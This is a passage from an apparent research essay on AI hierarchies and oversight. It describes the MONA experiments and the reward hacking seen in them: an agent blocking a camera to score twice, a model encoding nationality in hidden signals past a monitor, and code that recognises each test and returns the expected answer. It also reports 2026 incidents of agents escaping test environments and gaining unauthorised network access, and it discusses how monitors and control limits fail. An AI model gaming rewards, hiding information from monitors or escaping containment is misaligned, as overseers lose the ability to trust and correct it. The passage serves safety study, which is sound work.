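
The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. An agent can score twice if it first blocks the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures for a neural-network version, using data the DeepMind team released. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of cases. The MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. In a simpler version, Farquhar and colleagues gradually lengthened the horizon and found that cheating became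 more likely.

The team built these toy problems to provoke this kind of cheating, and told the coding model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. Still, the results are direct evidence that a shorter horizon can remove a reason to misbehave without anyone having to spot the misbehaviour.

### What the overseer has to get right

MONA relies on the overseer rather than the system for foresight, so the method is only as good as the overseer's judgement. In *43* (Filan, 2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan suggested to David Lindner, one of MONA's lead researchers, that MONA would have favoured neither easy nor thorough tests if both had earned the same reward in the first step. Lindner agreed. He thinks the rater, a language model instructed to check only correctness, also scored more thorough tests slightly higher, as a person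 would. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The overseer therefore need not recognise a hack, but must rate its first step at least slightly below honest work.

The overseer also has to judge the action without seeing how it turns out. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the rater's opinion with a trial run. A fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and made a decision, and when the quality of that decision became the approval, the hidden signals came back. Farquhar and colleagues rank kinds of approval by safety. In one of the safest, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the job personally. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real outcome and rewards that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. A prediction market falls between them, because its traders might foresee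 a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating.

Filan retold a related objection that Ngo had raised in 2020, in which an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer predicts that the finished book will sell well and approves the paragraph, without noticing that the book will be propaganda for AI. The system thus learns a long-range plan through approval of a single step. Filan added that the danger arises when the overseer can predict the good result but not the bad way of achieving it. Lindner accepted that such a policy could score well under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to produce it.

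Filan's next example, which matters more for a hierarchy, is an AI system that sets up another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer can tell that the new optimiser will hit its target, but not how. Lindner called this the key problem in choosing an approval signal. The problem would arise routinely with a coordinator, whose whole job is to hand work to other optimisers.

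MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, and the team suppressed this with a penalty on long programs. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the system could not do irreversible harm. Developers might let an agent work for an hour and then ask whether its approach makes sense, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result.

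### What a short horizon costs

A MONA system will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training. That was an improvement in the coding experiment, because the measured reward was wrong, but it is a drawback when the reward is right and the overseer cannot see why an action is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. AlphaGo would probably not have learned it if human approval had replaced the final score in its training.

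Nobody has measured how large this loss of performance would be in realistic work, and the DeepMind team argues about it mostly from examples. Lindner is optimistic because judging is easier than inventing. He often recognises a good research proposal he would never have thought of, so he expects a system could become a much better researcher than its overseer. Filan proposed a cleaner test, which is to train a Go program using a strong amateur's judgement as the approval and see how far it surpasses the amateur. The team presents MONA as preparation for systems whose strategies people cannot follow. It does not recommend the method for current systems, whose cheating it considered detectable and fairly harmless when it wrote the paper.

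In the original Camera Dropbox, the overseer's approval came from a known good policy, which no real overseer would have. In a later project, Heath replaced this with approval that a program had learned from examples. No cheating appeared, but even in the best run the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this to the short training, which lasted at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original. An agent that mostly fails at the task has had little chance to cheat, so it is still unclear whether learned approval would prevent cheating.

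The other project, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), studies how the training reward affects a model's planning, but not whether the model misbehaves. Models rewarded for the final outcome came closest to ideal long-range planning, while models rewarded for immediate progress came closest to a rule that looks one step ahead. A third group received rewards at every step that left the best overall strategy unchanged, and these models still planned far ahead. Feedback on each step therefore does not shorten a system's planning horizon if training still adds up the rewards. According to Lindner, developers who train reasoning models with "process supervision" today typically do add them up.

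### Resources

Resource limits cover budgets, computing time, and access to machines, networks and laboratories. They rule out projects that need a lot of any of these, such as copying a large model onto other computers. Drexler adds that a system with little computing time cannot search very far for a strange plan, because searching uses computing time.

Many harmful actions cost little. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to make money online and discovers it can email people ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay. Almost any budget would cover a few emails, so restricting what the agent may send would be more effective than capping its spending.

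These limits also depend on the software that enforces them. In 2026, AI agents got out of the test environments that were supposed to contain them. A system that can find flaws in software can use that skill to try to get around its own limits, so this protection weakens as systems improve, unless security improves just as fast.

### Information

The strictest version of this limit comes from an earlier proposal, Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015). Drexler imagines that AI systems can already build better AI systems, that nobody understands what is inside them, and that commercial pressure makes people use them anyway. He suggests using AI's ability to improve AI systems to make them smaller. Developers would ask one system to rewrite another so that the second keeps its ability to learn but has the shortest possible description (MDL stands for "minimum description length").

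The rewriting would remove most facts, because they take up space and a learner can pick them up later. It would leave things such as mathematics and logic. It would also remove vocabulary, such as the words of Chinese, which the system could not work out again from logic or mathematics. It would remove plans for acting in the world too, because a specific plan has to include specific facts.

Developers would then teach each copy of this almost empty learner one subject and record everything they taught it. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. One copy might learn the structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of designing a hypersonic aircraft, and never encounter politics or human language. A second round of shrinking could remove its ability to learn anything new. It would receive problems and return answers only in engineering notation, while a separate system talked to users.

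This limit is appealing because people need not understand how a system represents its knowledge. If a fact is missing from everything the system has received, and the system cannot infer it, the system cannot use it or pass it on, in code or otherwise. But Drexler thinks the bounds on what a system can infer are only sometimes clear, and says it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much it can infer from ordinary knowledge about the world. His example of translation also shows that some tasks need knowledge of almost everything.

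MONA's loan experiment shows how a weaker version of the limit fails. The model had access to the applicant's nationality in its first step, and the monitor inspected only what it wrote, so the information still got through in hidden signals. Ordinary training produced these signals even in a run where the researchers had accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality openly. A developer who wanted to be sure would delete the field from the model's input. For the leukaemia programme, that means controlling what each specialist receives, because filtering what it writes afterwards is much less reliable.

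### Memory between tasks

Developers can also start every task from the same saved copy of a system and discard whatever it learned on the last one. Such a system cannot build up knowledge about its users across tasks or pursue a project that outlasts a single task. Drexler notes that software engineers also like this arrangement because a system that always starts in the same state behaves consistently and is easier to debug.

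Forgetting everything is wasteful, so he would let a separate "curator" keep a catalogue of good designs, such as bridges or circuits, that later systems could look up. The curator would store each design in a standard, compact form with little room for anything else. This catalogue is a kind of memory, and its safety depends on how strict the form is. Circuit designs are easy to standardise, but notes on how to persuade a hospital to join a trial would have to be in ordinary language, and the loan experiment shows how much ordinary language can hide.

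Drexler stresses that learning happens in training, and that the finished system simply carries out what it learned. In a summary of Drexler's work, Rohin Shah objects that this separates training and use too neatly, because the worrying systems are those that go on learning or planning while in use. Developers sometimes train systems to learn from new experience. Even without that, a system that can write to an external memory could run its own planning process, separate from its training procedure. Wiping the system between tasks is then pointless unless someone also wipes the files it writes to.

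### Limited planners and dangerous plans

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, questions whether a system's plans would be harmless even if all these limits held. A planning service asked for a plan to cure cancer might have an hour and a fixed amount of computing, and stop when it delivers the plan. The plan could still involve deceiving anyone who could block it, or even causing human extinction, since that would also end cancer. Whoever carried out such a plan would be seeking power, even though the planner was not.

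Shah accepted that the instrumental goals could reappear in the plan, "one level up" from the system that wrote it. He thought they would be easier to deal with there because people can read a plan and ask for one that interprets the request sensibly instead of literally. He admitted that he could not really say why this made such a difference. Wei Dai raised the possibility that someone in a hurry would strip out the features that make plans readable to people and have the planner write directly for machines.

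Drexler's rule of scoring each plan as if the client had adopted it does not help, because a plan that works by deceiving a regulator would still score well. Approval of the kind MONA uses would help more, because a step earns no reward for being effective unless the overseer can see why it is a good idea. How developers train a planner therefore matters a great deal. A planner that learns from simulated outcomes has nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, which Farquhar and colleagues rank near the bottom for safety. Shah's reply is good as long as the plans are readable and someone capable reads them, but the limits on the planner do not guarantee either condition.

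### Whether the limits leave enough ability

Ngo argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He thinks the most capable systems may come from training agents in rich simulated worlds, much as people learn by acting fairly freely in the real one. Calling such an agent a service afterwards would not give it a bounded goal. But he accepts that developers can train many services to be naturally limited and short-sighted, and he thinks a collection of services is much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent.

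Drexler answers that developers could extract one skill from the broadly trained agent into a compact system that lacks the agent's other knowledge and its goals. This may be easier than teaching the skill from scratch. The plan is reasonable for skills that can be cleanly separated from the rest of what the agent has learned, but it requires somebody to train the dangerous agent first and keep it under control in the meantime.

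Soares makes the same point more strongly. If developers split intelligence into separate services, he expects that either the services will lack what makes intelligence powerful and be unable to do anything important, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to pose the whole alignment problem.

Davidad largely agreed about where the problem would end up. In his architecture, the compartment with enough general intelligence is the one that searches for policies, and he would control it by checking its output against formal specifications. He did not object to the claim that his plan avoids the central problem, if that problem is to build a system people would happily defer to forever. He saw the plan as a compromise for a world with little time. Another participant thought this definition set the bar too high. For them, the central problem is to build a system that gains knowledge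 people lack, in order to do an impressive task, without killing them. On that view, the trouble starts earlier, when AI systems build the scientific model of the world. Davidad replied that this step would mostly organise science people already know, and that superhuman ingenuity would be used in the engineering, where the checks apply.

Davidad's answer is to let the compartment be as clever as necessary and to rely on the check, rather than on limits, for safety. This is a strong position where someone can write the specification, as with the firewalls in the current Safeguarded AI programme. Where no one can, Soares's objection stands, at least for tasks that need a very capable planner. Many tasks do not need one. Building an incubator controller, for example, is unlikely to involve the alignment problem.

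### When the specialist is a prompt

Much of this theory assumes that developers build a specialist for its task. Today's specialists, like those in Co-Scientist, are usually general models with a role described in a prompt. Some of the limits carry over to these prompted models much better than others.

Limits on resources still work for a general model, because they don't depend on the model itself. A developer can give the trial designer a small budget, no network access and permission to write in only one folder, whatever else it knows how to do. Resetting memory also works if the developer clears the model's notes as well as its conversation, although agents on long jobs are more useful when they keep notes. Drexler also suggests monitoring which other services a system uses. A system that organises food production may reasonably use a delivery service, but a request for help making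 nerve poisons should set off an alarm. This monitoring works equally well for a general model that has to request its tools.

Developers can only partly limit the information a general model has. The model already has broad knowledge of chemistry, computer security and human psychology, so they cannot control how much it knows overall. They can still withhold particular facts, such as passwords, patients' names, or which AI supervisor will review the work.

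Limits on the task and the time horizon weaken most when the specialist is a prompted general model. Drexler argued that optimising a system hard for one task would leave it with no spare abilities, but prompting a general model only instructs it not to use its other abilities. A developer can stop a prompted specialist after an hour, but this does not change what its training rewarded. If that training rewarded final outcomes on long tasks, *Agentic In-Context Learning* suggests that the model will have learned to plan ahead and will still have that ability in a one-hour job. Developers could use MONA to train the general model itself, but this would reduce its performance in every role it plays.

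The limits that still hold are therefore mostly those that restrict what a system can do. Those meant to leave it with no reason to seek power now depend on how the developer trained the underlying model. For specialists of this kind, the first premise depends on the same alignment work that the hierarchy might have replaced, and the limits on what the system can do contain the damage if that work fails.

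## Dividing a task among AI systems and passing it between levels

The safety case holds only if large tasks can be divided into limited ones and the intentions of the people at the top are preserved as work passes down through several levels and back up. AI safety researchers have mostly argued about whether difficult thinking can be divided at all. Economists modelled what a hierarchy loses between levels long before that debate, and researchers have recently begun to compare the performance of teams of AI agents with that of single agents.

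### Christiano's amplification

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, developed iterated amplification, the best-known scheme for decomposing tasks. He wanted to train AI systems on questions so hard that a person can't answer them, or even mark the answers. The method alternates two steps.

In the amplification step, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI assistant. Suppose the leukaemia council asks whether to halt a trial early. The person splits this into smaller questions, such as how many patients the drug has harmed, how likely that number would be by chance, and what the other patients would lose if the trial stopped. Each copy answers one question without seeing the others. The person reads the answers, perhaps asks more questions, and combines the answers into a recommendation.

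In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to give the same recommendation directly. If this works, the new assistant is nearly as good as the person and the copies were together. The person then goes back to the amplification step with copies of the new assistant, which can handle harder sub-questions. In symbols,

*A*ₖ₊₁ = Distil(*H* + copies of *A*ₖ)

where *H* is the person and *A*ₖ is the assistant after *k* rounds. If the person asks ten sub-questions each time, one answer from the assistant after three rounds approximates the work of a tree with 111 people in it (1 + 10 + 100) and 1,000 of the original assistants at the bottom.

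The person and the copies should always know more than the assistant they are training, so they can judge its answers even when the person alone could not. But distillation compresses the whole tree into one model, so the finished assistant has no separate parts whose messages anyone could read. Amplification therefore uses an organisation to train one system to be trustworthy, rather than keeping the organisation running as Drexler proposes. Both ideas fail if hard questions cannot be divided into smaller ones.

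In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the training loop on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Without being given the right answers, the model learned almost as well as one trained directly on them. However, the researchers wrote a short program to split the problems, so the experiment covered only problems that somebody already knew how to divide.

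### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubted that the scheme could work on anything difficult. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) starts from a point Christiano accepts, that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. Christiano had once told Yudkowsky that the tree without distillation would be made up of people who each live for a single day and pass messages to one another, without any of them having any idea of the overall picture.

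Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's example, a person who knows only English sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese. The person does not understand the conversation, so they could not use it to order a dish they like. Yudkowsky argues that good people who carry out the steps of a calculation they do not understand likewise cannot make its result good.

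Yudkowsky also asked readers to suppose that each agent runs for at most one day, starts out knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. One can explain a second derivative to a beginner by talking about acceleration, but he knew of no metaphor that would let someone without calculus use this method in a design. He expected the agents to succeed only if they were, in effect, running a program much cleverer than themselves without understanding it, in which case their good intentions would have no influence on what the program did.

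Christiano replied that systems go wrong because some specific process has optimised them for the wrong thing. He would start with weak agents that do no dangerous optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds none, and repeat. This plan, he said, did not rely on good parts to make a good whole. He agreed that well-meaning agents could still end up running a dangerous optimiser, for instance by searching for whatever output wins their own approval, and that this would put everyone "back to square one". He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was over how far thinking can be decomposed, and he hoped they could find simple tasks to test this.

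Yudkowsky also pointed out that a tree of people has no external measure of whether its answers are improving. AlphaGo could keep improving because the rules of Go determine who has won, but people answering an open question can only use their own judgement to decide whether the latest answer is better than the last. Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believes that people who did this would eventually reach good enough answers.

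Distillation also risks producing a system with unintended behaviour that is hard to detect. Developers can easily test that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out mobile-phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would have no such unintended behaviour, and Yudkowsky found this the most promising part of the scheme. But he argued that a system would have to be far more capable than a person to imitate them exactly, much as it is harder to play Go exactly like a past master than to beat one.

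Christiano agreed and said he did not depend on exact imitation. He proposed letting the amplified overseer see the weaker system's reasoning, so that it could spot hidden aims, and searching separately for situations in which the system might behave badly. He called both hard problems and said he would be largely convinced he was "doomed" if either proved impossible. By his own account, dividing the work still requires research on making the individual system trustworthy.

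AI systems have since done mathematics far beyond Hessian-free optimisation, but this does not settle the argument, because current models learn calculus in training, before they join any team. Developers have never had to assemble an understanding of calculus from agents that lacked it. Today's hierarchies avoid Yudkowsky's problem by using very capable parts, so it matters more that each part is trustworthy.

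### Work that needs the whole picture

Some tasks are hard to divide even when every worker is capable. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo gives writing that essay as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time. The impression came from conversations, reading and years of background knowledge, and it changed as he wrote. He could not see how one AI service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them, because the first would have to pass on an impression that was hard to put into words.

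Ngo objects to requiring that a powerful AI system have internal divisions that people specify or can at least follow, though he does not claim that it would have no divisions. Systems that learn their own internal structure tend to outperform those whose structure people designed, because people do not know what the best structure is. He thinks this probably counts against amplification too, but less strongly, since amplification allows many layers of splitting that no person can follow before it reaches questions that a person could answer. This flexibility makes oversight harder, because oversight is easiest when people can follow the divisions.

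Splitting a task and recombining the results is itself a task, and Ngo doubts that it can be tightly limited. A coordinator that directs many specialists on unfamiliar work needs a broad understanding of the world and must run for a long time to monitor complicated plans. If it had a goal of its own, it could use the specialists to pursue that goal. Ngo expects that Drexler would build the coordinator from limited services too, which again raises the question of whether that division of work could compete with a single system.

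### The comparison with human organisations

In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth mocks the tree of helpers as an infinite bureaucracy. Its supporters reply that, unlike real bureaucrats, everyone in it would be trying to help. Wentworth answers that most real bureaucrats are decent people who are trying to help, and that their organisations are still slow and clumsy because it is hard to coordinate people and to define where one person's work stops and another's begins.

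He also describes a selection effect that he and others call "unconscious economics". A department that makes its work look valuable gets a larger budget, whether or not anyone in it set out to exaggerate. Over time, habits that win resources spread through the organisation, and good intentions do little to stop this.

Ought, a research non-profit, tested decomposition on people. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for claims about film reviews, some valid and some not. Each participant judged whether a single step was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. The group caught some of the invalid arguments because individual steps looked implausible. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought judged the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. This disagreement would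 matter more in a task divided over more levels, because one wrong verdict can cause the group to reject a valid argument or accept an invalid one.

Ought later had more success with language models. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which people divide a question into steps for a model, see which step goes wrong, and divide that step further. Applied to research papers, the procedure raised accuracy over a less divided approach from 25 to 65 per cent in describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, and from 53 to 70 per cent in judging whether patients had kept to their treatment. Because people kept repairing the division until it worked, these results show what a well-designed split can do for a narrow, repeated question. They are little evidence of how well a coordinator could divide a question nobody has asked before.

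Defenders of decomposition think the comparison with offices is unfair to AI. Copies of one model have no careers to advance, as Zoellner noted, and they are identical, which removes much of the reason for office politics. A firm has to teach its procedures to each new employee, but developers could design a good protocol once and give it to every copy. One defender imagined a coalition of his own copies and was confident that it would do much better than he could alone, if the copies had time to learn and adapt a protocol. Wentworth imagined the same thing and agreed about small teams, but he thought his copies would manage mainly because they would avoid using very many copies.

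The defender also suggested that the outside world forces rules on large bureaucracies that small teams can ignore, but would not force such rules on AI systems. Wentworth replied that safety measures may be such rules, since requiring every agent to keep its reasoning transparent so that people can check it creates paperwork for the team. The defender accepted that selection could become a major problem too, but did not think the evidence from real organisations shows that it makes teams of agents useless.

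Using identical copies addresses the objection about politics better than the one about selection. Developers keep the prompts, agents and protocols that score well, so a team of agents without ambitions can still come to produce work that looks good to whoever scores it.

### Control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson built a simple model of what happens to an instruction in a large firm. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), he assumed that only a fraction *a* of a subordinate's work serves the superior's intentions. The rest goes to misunderstandings and to the subordinate's own purposes. If every handover keeps the same share, then *n* handovers keep

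*a* × *a* × … × *a* = *aⁿ*

With *a* = 0.9, about 0.59 (0.9⁵) is left after five handovers. About two fifths of the work at the bottom therefore does not serve what those at the top wanted, even though nobody in this firm does a bad job by ordinary standards. Reports also lose something on the way up. If they lose as much as instructions do, a message that goes down five levels and back up passes through ten handovers, which leaves about 0.35.

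| Share kept at each handover | After 2 handovers | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Williamson wanted to explain why firms do not grow for ever. If each manager has *s* subordinates and each handover preserves a fraction *a* of the intended work, a firm with *n* handovers has *sⁿ* workers at the bottom, who do (*as*)*ⁿ* workers' worth of intended work. With ten subordinates per manager, five handovers and *a* = 0.9, 100,000 workers do the intended work of about 59,000. Another level would still add output, but the firm would pay for more managers and get less from each worker, so at some point adding levels stops being worthwhile. This limit is weaker for AI, because another thousand copies of a model cost far less than another thousand employees. An AI hierarchy could therefore stay profitable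 at a size where much of its work no longer serves anyone's intentions.

Two of the model's simplifications matter for safety. Williamson assumed that lost intention never comes back, but a supervisor who compares the work with the original request can restore some of it. If checks at each handover restore four fifths of the loss, the share kept at each handover rises from 0.9 to 0.98, and about 0.90 of the original intention remains after five handovers. He also treated all intention as one quantity, but in practice it matters a great deal which part is lost. A coordinator might pass on the task perfectly and leave out the ethical constraints that came with it.

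AI systems have some clear advantages in keeping *a* high. A coordinator can forward the council's request word for word to every specialist, along with the minutes of the meeting. Copies of the same model will probably read an ambiguous phrase in the same way, and personal concerns don't distract them. But if they all misread the phrase in the same way, nobody inside the hierarchy will notice. A specialist that knows only its instructions also lacks the years of context that let an experienced employee guess what the boss meant. The limits on information that make a specialist safer may therefore lower *a*.

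### What teams of AI agents gain and lose

The broadest measurements come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compares single agents with teams of agents given the same tools, instructions and total number of working steps. The study covers 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but it does not measure *a* itself.

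There were four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their results without comparing them. In a centralised team, the agents work under a coordinator that also reviews their work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree. A hybrid team has both a coordinator and some conversation between agents.

Results depended mostly on the task. On questions for a financial analyst, a single agent succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time and a centralised team 63.1 per cent. One agent could read the news about a merger while another went through official filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. On a planning task set in the game *Minecraft*, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, which succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time. The centralised team succeeded 28.2 per cent of the time and the independent team 17 per cent.

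The records of the *Minecraft* runs show why. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes only a moment, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent had necessary work. The team used its limited budget on messages about a task that didn't divide into separate parts.

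Averaged over all six sets of tasks, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45 per cent of the cases. On a test of repairing real software, where most of the models had passed that level, all four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent. If this pattern holds, better models will remove the practical reason for dividing many of today's tasks, and developers who still divide them will be using extra computation for the sake of safety. The increase in this study was moderate, with teams using between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens, the fragments of text in which developers measure a model's work. Christiano had told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom his approach.

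Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, but these figures are weaker evidence for using a coordinator than they seem. They estimate, from the records of each run, how much extra work the agents' coordination failures cause, not how many answers are wrong. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, error amplification no longer had a statistically significant link to performance.

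*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites the two large figures beside a theorem about how errors build up. Suppose each of *n* agents gets its part wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one surviving error spoils the result. Without any checking, the team fails with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

which is at most *n* times the failure rate of one agent. A coordinator that catches a share *d* of the errors replaces *p* with *p*(1 − *d*). Take four agents that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time. Unchecked, the team fails about 18.5 per cent of the time. If the coordinator catches three errors in four, the team fails about 4.9 per cent of the time, which is as good as one agent.

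The theorem helps show how good a coordinator has to be, but the amplification of 17.2 cannot be an example of it. Kim and colleagues used teams of up to four agents, so the theorem would cap amplification at four. It also assumes that errors are independent, as Zoellner's calculation about inspectors did.

A coordinator can spread errors as well as stop them. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a mistake as an infection that passes between agents. Early on, the mistake spreads if

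*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

where *β* is how readily an agent picks up a mistake from another, *δ* is how readily it recovers, and *ρ*(*A*) measures how closely the network connects the agents. In the experiments, mistakes quickly took over teams organised around a hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. This fits with the benefits of checking. A coordinator that notices a mistake can stop it from going any further, but one that believes it will pass it to every specialist below. The same position in the hierarchy makes the coordinator the best place for a check and the worst place for an error.

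All these experiments used small teams, and the models in the largest comparison are now more than a year old. The *Minecraft* result probably reflects the structure of the task more than the weakness of the models, so it should apply to newer models better than the 45 per cent threshold does.

### Hundreds of agents on one problem

The much larger teams of 2026 have mostly worked on problems that are easy to divide. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. A month later, nobody knew what the new system does. A search like this suits a hierarchy because each agent can take part of the data, few of them need to know what the others are doing, and one success is enough.

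How much of the direction came from people is disputed. CNN's report *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *The New York Times*, Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them.

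If Mestre is right about the guidance, the search is less impressive as an example of autonomous AI but closer to what supporters of hierarchical oversight recommend, because people chose where the agents should search. The dispute also shows that people can't tell from a finished result which level of a hierarchy made the important decisions. To find out, they need a record of the instructions at each level.

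Mathematics allows even better handovers. In August a small team at Anthropic had Claude agents translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents finished in a little under two weeks. The platform kept each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof, so an agent could use another agent's result without reading the proof. The final theorem depends on 29,511 smaller ones, according to Anthropic's technical report. Each agent received an exact statement to prove, and Lean would reject a proof of anything else. For this kind of work *a* is effectively 1, and tens of thousands of handovers do no harm. The agents also had a known route to follow, because their plan stayed close to Andrew Wiles's original proof.

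Agents need to communicate more when research has no known route. In September, an OpenAI effort solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* that the successful group had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and reached a solution in 88 hours. Different groups tried different versions of the problem. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gathered insights from each group for the others, and a partial result about a simpler set of equations was fed back into the search. The agents divided the labour, but the effort relied on something to keep combining their findings as the search progressed, which is the job Ngo thought would be hardest to limit.

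Zoellner's *Bureaucracy of AIs* treated the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, as a problem that such an organisation could not solve. In the summer an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, then coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half while the employee sent little more than encouragement. The subagents reviewed one another's work and proved the main finding again from scratch. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they raised the share of cases in which it is known to hold from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

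The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came in November from the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a description of months of repeated work in which Alpöge's expertise guided the model. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge writes that he chose two ideas to combine and found the right setting for them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. A 2026 post about the proof on the blog Grey Enlightenment points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power this took. It is therefore unclear whether many copies of Claude shared the work or one did most of it.

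The proof does not strictly refute Zoellner, whose prediction was about organisations made of roughly human-level systems. Claude was well past that level by the end of this project, at least in number theory. The developers who proved the hypothesis made the system itself superhuman and had a person choose its direction, rather than getting superhuman results by combining near-human systems.

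## AI systems that check other AI systems

The proof assistant Lean can check every step of a mathematical proof, but no program can do the same for a clinical trial protocol or a month of an AI agent's work on a company's computers. Someone has to read and judge such work, and AI systems produce far more of it than people can read. Hierarchical oversight therefore relies on AI supervisors to do most of the reading.

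In 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, for further cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all.

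This search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts, which relied on an AI agent, had found only three. It missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. AI supervisors can save people decades of reading, but someone still has to check that they searched the right material.

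### Critics, monitors and escalation

A critic looks for faults in a plan before anyone acts on it, while a monitor watches a system at work. Developers now typically have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning about them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute. In 2019, Drexler proposed a similar approach in which the checking systems would be about as capable as the systems they check, and would either warn people of a problem or intervene.

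Escalation means passing a case to a higher level, and eventually to a person. The simplest rule is to escalate whenever an AI system is unsure of the answer, but a system that is confident and wrong would then not escalate. Drexler suggests a better rule, which is to escalate the decisions people would want to be asked about. He expects AI systems to be better at predicting what people care about than what they would approve. A supervisor in the leukaemia programme might be unable to predict whether the council would accept a trial that enrols children, but it could easily predict that the council would want to be asked. It should escalate that question and leave the incubator's temperature to the specialist.

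### A tiered system for medical questions

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind for healthcare, modelled on how a hospital passes cases from nurse to physician to specialist. One AI agent reads the case and decides which roles it needs, such as a cardiologist or an ethicist. Another assigns those roles to three tiers and decides which tier should handle the case first.

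Each medical agent returns a risk level from "low" to "critical", a confidence score between 0 and 1, its reasons, and a yes or no on escalation. A case moves up a tier if any agent in the current tier votes yes, or if the tier as a whole does. The agents above can decline the case and send it back down with their comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and discussions and writes the assessment. The system chooses its team at the start, so it cannot bring in another specialist if the case proves harder than it looked.

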